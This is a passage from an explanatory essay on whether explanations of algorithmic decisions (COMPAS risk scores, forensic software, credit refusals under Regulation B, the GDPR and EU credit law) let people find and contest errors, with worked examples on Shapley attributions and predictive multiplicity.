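He had only the first. The second would have harmed Northpointe very little, since one extra score reveals almost nothing about the formula. The third would also have let a lawyer challenge the design. New York's version already included each prisoner's official disciplinary record, so question 19 added a staff member's opinion on much the same subject. Rodríguez found that some men with recent violence on their records had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked "no".

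A post-hoc explanation might have saved Rodríguez some of the work of finding the error. If Northpointe had calculated SHAP values for his score, question 19 would probably have ranked near the top, and he would have known which answer to dispute. But the explanation would have given "notable disciplinary issues" as the reason for the score. Although that would have described the model accurately, only someone who knew Rodríguez's record would have noticed that it was wrong about him. A parole board that didn't know his record might have found the score more convincing with the explanation than without it.

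An attribution can also hide an error. Staff might forget to record that a prisoner completed a treatment programme. If the reference case used for comparison has no completed programme, the attribution for treatment will be zero, and the prisoner would have to read the whole form to find the omission.

Some errors also lower the score. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found many defendants with long criminal histories but low scores, which they took as a sign that errors are frequent in criminal justice databases. These defendants have no reason to complain, so an agency that relies on defendants to report mistakes will mostly hear about scores that are too high. To find scores that are too low, it would have to audit a sample of forms itself.

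### Did COMPAS use race?

In 2016 ProPublica compared defendants' COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether they later reoffended. It reported that the software falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants, and that white defendants were more likely to get a low score and then reoffend. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

ProPublica's linear approximation of the scores also gave race some weight, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even among people of similar age and record. This claim about how the software works rests on different evidence from the claim about false labels, which concerns the software's effects.

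An invented example shows how the linear model could mislead. Suppose a score depends only on age and falls steeply among the young: 8 points at 20, 3 at 30 and 2 at 40. In the available data, half of group A are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in group B is 30. An analyst who doesn't know the formula fits a straight line in age plus a constant for group membership, and gets

$$\text{score} = 12 - 0.3 \times \text{age} + 2 \;\text{(if in group A)}$$

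| | Age 20 | Age 30 | Age 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score, either group | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Linear model, group A | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Linear model, group B | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The linear model reproduces every score in the data exactly, but it adds two points for belonging to group A, while the real formula adds none. The two points compensate for the linear model's inability to represent a nonlinear effect of age. The two formulas give different scores only for people who are not in the data, such as a 30-year-old in group A. Anyone who could run the real software on such a person would see the mistake immediately, but nobody outside the company can do this when the model is secret.

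In real data the groups overlap in age, so analysts can at least look for a curve. Rudin and colleagues did this and found that COMPAS does not seem to be linear in age. When they subtracted their estimate of the curve, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race. This removes ProPublica's evidence that COMPAS used race, but it does not prove that COMPAS ignored race, because Rudin and colleagues were also guessing at the formula from its outputs. ProPublica's assumption of a straight line matched what COMPAS's creator had said, so secrecy contributed to the mistake.

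A score can have these unequal effects without using race. In the example, if a score of 8 counts as high risk, only members of group A can be wrongly labelled as high risk, even though the formula ignores the group. Rudin and colleagues found that a simple model based entirely on age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. The critics conclude that the measure can't show that a score is biased in how it treats race. But a Black defendant who would not have reoffended is harmed just as much by a false high-risk label based on age as by one based on race.

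The distinction matters most for the remedy. A developer can remove race from a score that uses it, but that won't change a disparity that comes from age and criminal history. In that case, the court has to decide whether to use those factors, where to set the threshold, or whether to use the score at all. An explanation that wrongly identified race as a factor would lead people to the wrong remedy.

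### Three rules from Broward County

Rudin sets COMPAS beside a model that fits in a few lines. A method called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced it from the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person:

1. is a man aged 18 to 20
2. or is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
3. or has more than three prior offences.

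The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that their rates of true and false positives and negatives are similar to those of COMPAS in the same county. The comparison slightly favours the rules, because they came from Broward County data and COMPAS did not. The two models may also make different predictions for the same people, and a yes-or-no prediction carries less information than a ten-point score. Still, the case for a secret formula is weak if it requires 130 answers and a licence fee but is not clearly more accurate than rules based on age, sex and prior offences.

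The rules would have changed what a defendant could dispute. They require only three facts, so at the same 1% error rate per fact, about 3% of forms would contain an error, and the defendant could check all three in a minute. Sex matters only in the first rule, so nobody would need to argue about how the model used it.

The rules probably would not have given Loomis a better prediction. With 12 earlier arrests, he would very likely have met the third rule. But the judge would have seen that the prediction only reflected his criminal history, which was already one of the reasons for refusing probation. With COMPAS, a judge may count the same history twice without realising it, or may assume that the score reflects how serious the current crime is, which according to Rudin it does not.

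Publishing the rules would not remove unequal effects. Age and prior offences correlate with race in the data, so the rules may well produce a disparity like the one ProPublica found. But people could then trace the disparity to a particular rule and argue about whether to keep it.

### DNA software and face recognition

Investigative tools use deep networks more often than risk scores do. Modern face recognition systems use a deep network to turn each face into a list of numbers, then search a database for the closest match. Other forensic software uses statistical models that experts could in principle follow, and is opaque mainly because its owners keep it secret.

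In 2015 a California appeals court ruled in *People v. Chubbs* that the developer of TrueAllele, a program that analyses tiny or mixed samples of DNA, could withhold its source code from the defence as a trade secret. Washington Monthly reports that in a Pennsylvania death penalty case, the program matched Michael Robinson's DNA to a bandanna found near the scene of two murders. The judge refused Robinson's request for the code, partly because the developer might then decline to testify, but the jury acquitted Robinson.

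The argument that disclosure would ruin such companies looks doubtful. TrueAllele's main rival, STRmix, lets defendants examine its code under a protective order, which restricts what they may do with it, and in 2017 it claimed 54% of the US market. Code can also reveal things that an explanation of one result might not. When a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to hand over the code of a program it had developed, expert witnesses found an undisclosed function likely to help the prosecution.

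Source code would reveal much less about a face recognition network, because most of its behaviour depends on parameters learned in training. A saliency map might show that the network had compared the eyes and the jaw, but not whether the match was correct. A defendant would learn more from the system's error rate on images of similar quality and on people of the same race, sex and age. According to the New York Times article, some developers refused to disclose even their user manuals, which might have helped defence experts find out whether a program worked for some racial groups and not others.

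### What US courts may soon require

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, and it covers any AI system that an expert relies on. But a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face recognition system, without knowing how it works, may be able to present the result without meeting that standard, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by Jesse Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee.

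In 2025 the committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply the standard for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence presented without an expert. Public comment was mixed, and many people objected that "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee revised the rule in May 2026 but did not recommend adopting it. The revised draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result.

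Under the draft's official note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. They should also consider whether the other side has received enough information about how and why the process works. If nobody can explain the process, the court should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown it to be reliable. But that party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show, for instance through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

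A deep network could therefore meet the standard without any post-hoc explanation. That seems right for face recognition, where a measured error rate is more informative about a match than a heatmap. But the defence would have to be able to examine the studies, and the test conditions would have to resemble the case, because a low error rate on passport photographs is little guide to accuracy on a blurred image from a shop's camera.

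The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them. Under Bellin's proposal, a police officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit, and the existing exceptions would help judges decide which AI statements to admit. Furman argues that the rule probably doesn't fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine.

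A federal rule is still a long way off. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In June, the committee that reviews all the federal rules sent Rule 707 back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The drafting committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Bellin says the states have not agreed on a solution either.

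Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis or Rodríguez even if it had been in force, because it covers evidence at trial in federal courts. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the test for scientific evidence at trial, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court declined to consider the point because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Rodríguez was before a parole board, not a court.

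## What must a lender tell a rejected applicant?

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning reached the industry. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice with either the principal reasons or a statement of the applicant's right to them.

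Congress added the duty in 1976, and Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes behind it. Lenders who have to state their reasons should be less willing to discriminate, and applicants who learn the reasons can improve their applications or correct errors. Both purposes depend on the reasons being true. If a lender could reject someone because of race and then name a harmless factor, the requirement would not deter discrimination.

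The reasons must also be specific, so a lender can't simply write that the applicant missed the pass mark or fell short of its internal standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender. If one of the reasons was a factor such as the age of a car, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

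A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Most people would guess that, but "number of credit accounts" could mean too many or too few. In a black-box model, the same number might even help one applicant and hurt another.

If a lender used a credit score, another law requires it to tell the applicant which key factors lowered that score. The lender must still give its own reasons for the refusal, because those factors explain only the score.

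### What is left of the guidance on algorithms

The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. The first, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (CFPB, 2022), confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons. In effect, a lender that can't identify the reasons can't lawfully use the model to refuse people. The second (CFPB, 2023) repeated that the reasons must be accurate when a lender uses AI, and warned against ticking the nearest item on a sample form if the real reason isn't listed.

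Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both in May 2025, along with 65 other documents. The acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. He complained that much of the old guidance went beyond the law, but did not cite either circular as an example. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

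The legal duty remains, because the circulars only interpreted it. The Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation still require accurate and specific reasons, and none of them makes an exception for complex models. But enforcement has weakened. The CFPB said it would not prioritise action against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance, and that it was reducing enforcement to what the law strictly requires. It noted that the states and other federal agencies, including the banking regulators, have overlapping powers.

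Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026, but lenders must still send notices and must still not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups, even if they were unintended. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued in October over the changes.

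The loss of the effects test matters here because a notice can't replace it. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If a model rejects someone because of their rental history, and rental history is closely correlated with race, a notice that names rental history is accurate but doesn't tell the applicant about the correlation. Someone would have to compare the model's decisions across many applicants to find it.

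Some states are adding their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law will require banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct mistakes. This would help an applicant whose file contains an error in a factor that the notice doesn't name.

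### From attributions to a list of reasons

The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. Both suit a scorecard, a model that adds up points for each factor. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points were furthest below average. The lender can use the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results substantially similar to either of these.

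The law allows lenders to use either average, though the two can produce different reasons. Suppose an applicant has 10 points for income and 5 for credit history. If applicants who only just passed average 14 and 12, the applicant is 4 points short on income and 7 on credit history, so credit history is listed first. If all applicants average 22 and 14, the shortfalls are 12 and 9, so income is listed first.

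A large ensemble of decision trees doesn't give points for each factor, so the lender first has to calculate each factor's share of the score. Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed doing this with Shapley values, and the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. Shanklin and colleagues examine it in detail. It works as follows:

1. The model estimates the applicant's probability of default. Software converts this to log-odds, a scale on which 0 is an even chance and higher scores are riskier. The lender refuses anyone above a cut-off.
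2. The lender chooses a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. It groups related features into factors that it can name to an applicant. Several measures of credit history might become one factor.
4. The software calculates each factor's Shapley value relative to the reference profile, as for the refused loan applicant earlier but with groups of features in place of single ones.
5. The notice names the factors with the largest values.

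On a scorecard, if the reference has the average points of applicants who only just passed, step 4 gives exactly the same shortfalls as the first official method. The procedure therefore arguably extends that method to models that are not scorecards.

Shanklin and colleagues give the example of an applicant with four problems. Late payments raise the applicant's log-odds by 3, and recent credit inquiries raise them by 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise them by 4, but only in combination. Shapley values assign 2 points to each of these last two problems, so a notice that lists the two reasons with the highest values names late payments and inquiries.

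To see how much depends on the lender's choices, suppose that the reference profile scores 0 and that the lender refuses anyone above 3.5. The applicant scores 9.5. The table shows which two reasons the notice would name under different choices, and the applicant's new score if both problems disappeared:

| Choice | Reasons named | New score |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Late payments (3), inquiries (2.5) | 4 (refused) |
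| The reference is a barely approved applicant, who also has a short history and as many inquiries | Heavy use of credit (4), late payments (3) | 2.5 (approved) |
| History and use of credit form one factor | History and use of credit (4), late payments (3) | 2.5 (approved) |
| Late payments count as three separate measures, worth 1 each | Inquiries (2.5), then a tie between history and use of credit (2 each) | 3 (approved) |
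| The lender ranks factors by the effect of fixing each one alone | History (4), use of credit (4) | 5.5 (refused) |

Every row uses the same model and applicant. Each factor appears on at least one list, and under the original choices the applicant could fix both named problems and still be refused.

A factor is not counted against an applicant if the reference profile they are compared with has the same value for it. A lender could therefore keep a factor off the list of reasons by choosing a reference that matches the applicant on that factor. Nair and colleagues discuss several possible references, including the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. Their illustration uses a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of every input. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the cut-off, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short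 of approval, not how they differ from an excellent borrower.

That is good advice, but the law doesn't clearly require it. Shanklin and colleagues rely partly on the official method that uses applicants who barely passed, but the other official method uses all applicants. Applicants can also barely pass in many different ways. A lender could make the choice of applicants less arbitrary by averaging the results over a large sample of those who were barely approved.

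How a lender groups features can change which reasons it lists. Splitting one problem into several features can push it off the list, as happened to late payments in the table. Combining features can move a problem onto the list, but can also make the reason vague. "Credit history and use of credit" would leave the applicant unsure what to work on. Regulation B requires specific reasons, which puts some limit on combining features, but the official interpretation has no rule for grouping a model's inputs.

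The official interpretation forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason but does not define "principal". A lender could therefore list two reasons, stopping after inquiries (2.5 points), and leave out history and use of credit (2 points each), which together account for 4 of the 9.5 points. A list of four would include every factor.

How to treat joint effects is also an open question. Shapley values divide the 4 points so that they are counted only once. But if the record of heavy credit use is wrong, correcting it would lower the score more than correcting either of the named problems, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone would avoid this, but if either of two problems was enough for the penalty, as with debt and history in the earlier loan example, the ranking would give neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues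 conclude that a lender has to justify its choice by the purpose of the notice, and they offer no general rule.

The law is much clearer about which factors a notice may list. If the lender uses a credit scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored. This rules out notices based on SHAP with matching applicants or on a simple copy of the black box, because both can include a factor that played no part in the decision. The Wells Fargo procedure avoids this error, because replacing an input the model ignores never changes the score.

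### The European right to an explanation

The GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" applies to decisions made solely by automated means. That seemed to leave a gap when a credit agency calculates a score and a lender uses it, because the agency could say it hadn't made the decision and the lender could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a person credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about them. SCHUFA told the person their score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. This depends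 on how far the lender relies on the score in practice, so the ruling probably still applies if an employee signs every refusal but almost always follows the score.

*CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

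The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but the Court did not require them and left the matter for the Austrian court to judge. A single counterfactual may also fall short of the Court's standard, because it gives the outcome for one altered case but not the principles behind the decision. A bare list of SHAP values might be accurate, but most borrowers could not understand it without help.

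The judgment also bars national law from excluding trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose, whereas Eric Loomis had no comparable procedure in Wisconsin.

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers have also had rights under national laws that implement the EU's Consumer Credit Directive. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) treats the directive's Article 18(8) as the central provision for credit scoring. If the lender used automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the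 decision. Consumers can also give their view and ask for a review. Unlike the GDPR right, these rights apply even if the decision was not *solely* automated, so a lender can't avoid them by having a person approve the decision.

The Directive also limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Górski notes that researchers have tried scoring people by their social networks. If a faithful explanation showed that such data had affected a refusal, the applicant would have grounds to argue that the assessment was unlawful.

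The AI Act classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, and Article 86 of the Act provides another right to an explanation. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for this kind of high-risk system to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

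Borrowers may gain little from Article 86. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring. This argument is persuasive for ordinary consumer loans but weaker for mortgages, which the Directive does not cover. Mortgage borrowers might still argue that Article 86 adds to their rights.

Górski doubts that technical explanations help borrowers. Companies tend to provide either too little, such as only the fact that they used an AI system, or too much, such as formulas and weights unrelated to the person's situation. Górski would read the right to an explanation as including a legal justification, in which the lender shows why the refusal was right under the relevant rules. The borrower could then challenge that reasoning. But a lender could write a sound justification for a refusal that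 the model had reached on different grounds, so a legal justification can only supplement a faithful explanation. The Court's insistence on the principles *actually applied* supports this view.

### What bank supervisors ask

Bank supervisors are mainly concerned with whether a bank understands and controls its models well enough to avoid serious losses. US banks followed guidance called SR 11-7 for years, until the three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The revised version appears in *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under this version, the controls on a model should depend on how much harm it could do. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.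 The exclusion does not cover conventional machine-learning models that score loan applications.

The OCC has since issued a separate framework for supervising AI. Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised it in November 2026 for ignoring the risk that AI models reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. Its director of AI, Evan LeFlore, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal could call its processes credible. The group also complained that the framework leaves out the ultimate responsibility of boards and senior managers and is inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). LeFlore gave the agency some credit for addressing AI.

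Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, as well as independent audits of lending models. The guarantee would add little to the law, because Regulation B already entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. The audits would add more, because an applicant can't run the model to check whether the stated reasons are the real ones, and the CFPB has cut back its enforcement, partly because the banking agencies have similar powers. If Better Markets describes the OCC's framework correctly, the OCC has not used it to make up for the CFPB's reduced enforcement.

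Canada has taken a broader approach. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers the models of all federally regulated banks and insurers, including AI models. It sets controls in proportion to risk and does not prescribe any method of explanation.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has considered what supervisors should do when a bank can't fully explain a model. In *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from its Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues point out that explanation methods such as SHAP can be inaccurate or unstable. They suggest that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. They would be stricter about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. For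 that purpose, supervisors might allow complex models only for some types of lending, or set a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model calculates.

This trade-off makes sense for a model that detects fraud or forecasts losses, where the bank bears much of the cost of a mistake. It doesn't work for refusing loans in the United States, because Regulation B has no exception for accurate models. A bank could convince its supervisor that an opaque model is accurate and well controlled, and still be unable to write a lawful notice to the applicants it rejects.

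## Can an explanation help someone overturn a wrong decision?

A borrower who accepts a loan refusal needs recourse, which means changing their circumstances to get a better decision next time. Recourse works if the borrower, for example, pays off some debt, gets the loan and repays it. If the borrower thinks the refusal was a mistake, they need contestability, the ability to challenge the decision and have it reversed. The challenge is justified if they would have repaid the loan had the lender approved it the first time.

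Advice on recourse has to name something the person can change, such as debt, while a challenge to the decision often depends on something they can't change, such as race or age. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) concludes that one counterfactual can't be expected to serve both purposes. It adds that a lender can willingly help a borrower who wants to qualify next time, but has reasons to hide a mistake from one who wants the decision reversed.

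### Explanations that clash with common sense

Many people hope that an explanation will expose a bad decision by showing what it was based on. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, describe a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma came to hospital sooner and got faster, more focused treatment. But anyone who knew a little about asthma could see that having it was no reason to treat a patient as low-risk. In another case, LIME showed that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

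Selbst and Barocas doubt that common sense is usually such a good guide. If the pneumonia model had relied on a skin cancer diagnosis, a doctor would not have known whether the connection was real or a quirk of the data. People also invent reasons easily. While writing the article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow, and they suspect that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped. Machine learning is useful partly because it finds patterns nobody expected, so a rule against strange patterns would exclude some correct ones. They therefore also want developers to document why they built a model as they did.

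### Wrong about the applicant, or wrong nearby?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that a clash with common sense is a weak ground for reversal even when common sense is right. They judge decisions by the decision-maker's own aims. Suppose a lender wants to lend only to people who will repay. Let $y$ be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let $p(x)$ be the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's details $x$. The lender approves anyone whose probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, but has only an estimate $\hat p$ and the details on file, $\tilde x$, which may contain errors. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the actual decision is

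$$\hat d = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The decision is *normatively* wrong if it differs from $y$. It is *epistemically* wrong if it differs from what the lender would have decided if it had known the true probability and the true details.

Suppose a lender approves only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and 100 applicants have identical details. If 70 of them would repay, refusing all 100 is epistemically right, because their details support only a 70% chance, but normatively wrong for the 70 who would repay. If 90 would repay and the model wrongly puts their chance below 80%, refusing them is also epistemically wrong. Nobody can observe whether an applicant will repay when the lender decides, so most challenges have to target epistemic mistakes.

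For an example of a clash, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a standard dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. It refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. LIME also gave the size of the loan a small positive weight (0.0614). Most people would expect a larger request to reduce the chance of approval. Suppose they are right, and add some invented probabilities of repayment:

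| | Loan of 1,344 | Loan of 1,382 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 78% (refuse) | 82% (approve) |
| Truth, if the refusal was a mistake | 85% (approve) | 84% (approve) |
| Truth, if the refusal was correct | 75% (refuse) | 74% (refuse) |

The counterfactual is the same in both situations. If the true probabilities are 75% and 74%, the model's mistake is to approve the larger loan, which the applicant never requested. The clash therefore proves only that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near the applicant. A LIME explanation doesn't prove even that, because if the model estimated 60% and 62% when the truth was 60% and 59%, LIME could still give loan size a positive weight, although the model would correctly refuse both loans.

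Freiesleben and colleagues consider this a very weak signal, because most models make errors somewhere. Their own example is extreme, because they picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, and the tree was right on only 68% of test cases, when approving everyone would have been right on 70%.

Freiesleben and colleagues make the same argument about anchors, but less convincingly. An anchor might show that the model refuses anyone with a long loan and a poor current account, even though a common-sense rule would approve anyone with substantial savings. They argue that this conflict can't justify a reversal, but their example is a case the common-sense rule doesn't cover. If the rule is sound and the applicant has substantial savings, the refusal must be epistemically wrong. But the rule and the refusal are enough to establish this without the anchor, and most common-sense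 rules about credit have exceptions.

These results, like the earlier theorems on what explanations reveal, are about what a person can prove. A clash that doesn't prove a mistake may still be evidence of one.

### Evidence that could justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues name three other kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. Each requires something different from the lender or agency:

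| Evidence | What the lender or agency must provide | What the person must show |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good models disagree about the person | The share of those models that would decide differently | That there is no good reason to prefer the model used |
| The data about the person are wrong | The data on file and a limited number of test runs | The correct data |
| The model overlooked important facts | A chance to submit them and someone with authority to consider them | That they change the outcome |

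They argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all this, though that depends on reading its right to contest a decision broadly.

The first row describes predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models give the same person different predictions. Two models that are each wrong about 20% of people may agree about everyone or disagree about as many as 40%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying choices such as the random starting point, and 30 of them would approve a refused applicant. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being epistemically wrong about this person. In general,

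$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min(\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that refuse})$$

This assumes that the applicant's data are correct. The minimum is also a poor measure of how strong an appeal is, because it is 1% whether one or 99 of the 100 models would approve a refused applicant. An appeal body should look at the share of models that would approve the applicant. Disagreement among the models shows that the refusal depended partly on an arbitrary choice. That is a good reason to reconsider the refusal, but not always to reverse it, because disagreement doesn't establish which models are right. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement is greatest near the threshold and disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

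The number of people who could appeal on this ground depends on how often similarly accurate models disagree about individuals. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They used the records of 17,542 releases to build simple scoring models with whole-number weights. Similarly accurate models agreed about individuals far more often than in the theoretical worst case. More flexible models, such as those many lenders use, might disagree more.

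Where their models did disagree, Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest risk any model assigned, so nobody would need to appeal. This could miss more people who reoffend, and an external audit had already found that the existing tool missed many. Adding a model can lower a prisoner's assigned risk but never raise it, so the agency would have to fix the set of models in advance.

Measuring how much models disagree about a specific person is fairly easy. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, point out that a developer only has to retrain the model several times. They argue that the AI Act's accuracy rules already point towards reporting this disagreement. But under their proposal the information would go to the organisation using the system, so a refused borrower might still never see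 it.

Wrong data are a simpler ground for overturning a decision. If the model is sound and the corrected data would reverse its decision, the original decision was epistemically wrong. Glenn Rodríguez could see the wrong answer on his COMPAS form but could not get the software run again with the right one. A counterfactual explanation reveals such errors only by luck. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. She will notice the error if the counterfactual mentions a ratio she already meets, but not if it mentions something else. Showing her the bank's record would be simpler and more reliable.

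Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a right to query a system with changed inputs before any lawsuit, without seeing its internal workings. In a survey of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had some access to evidence, and in only one of the 11 in which they had none. Stewart coded all the cases alone and acknowledges that those with access probably differed in other ways, so the figures don't establish that access caused the success. Stewart also counted borderline cases as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, which made strong cases more likely to be classed as having access. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because US law shields platforms from liability.

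Overlooked facts are the best available ground for arguing that a decision is normatively wrong. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might submit early drafts and the document's version history. The school would not have to reveal anything about the model, but someone would have to consider the new evidence. No model has been trained on that evidence, so the student would also have to argue how much it should count.

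Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a theorem that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. As stated, the theorem fails for thresholds other than 50%. Suppose 100 applicants each have an 85% chance of repaying and the lender's threshold is 80%. The lender approves them all and is wrong about 15 people on average. New evidence then shows that 50 of them have a 95% chance and the other 50 have a 75% chance. The lender now refuses the second group and is wrong about 40 people on average, including 37.5 who would have repaid. This can still be the better policy, because an 80% threshold implies that a default is four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. With that weighting, the weighted total of errors falls from 60 to 47.5. More evidence therefore serves the lender's aims but does not necessarily reduce the number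 of unjust refusals.

### Enough for a review

Huang and Grote set a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues. They ask whether a counterfactual shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it could not justify a reversal by itself.

Their strongest example is discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is about the decision the applicant received, so it does more than show an error in a similar case. It might even justify reversing that decision. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, and their argument does not count against this use of counterfactuals.

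The applicant still has to obtain the right counterfactual, because an employer could truthfully reply that another year of experience would have been enough and never mention race. The right counterfactual may also have to change more than one characteristic, since changing race or sex alone might make no difference while changing both would have led to an interview. With ten characteristics that might be forbidden grounds, there are 1,023 combinations to check, even if each has only one alternative value.

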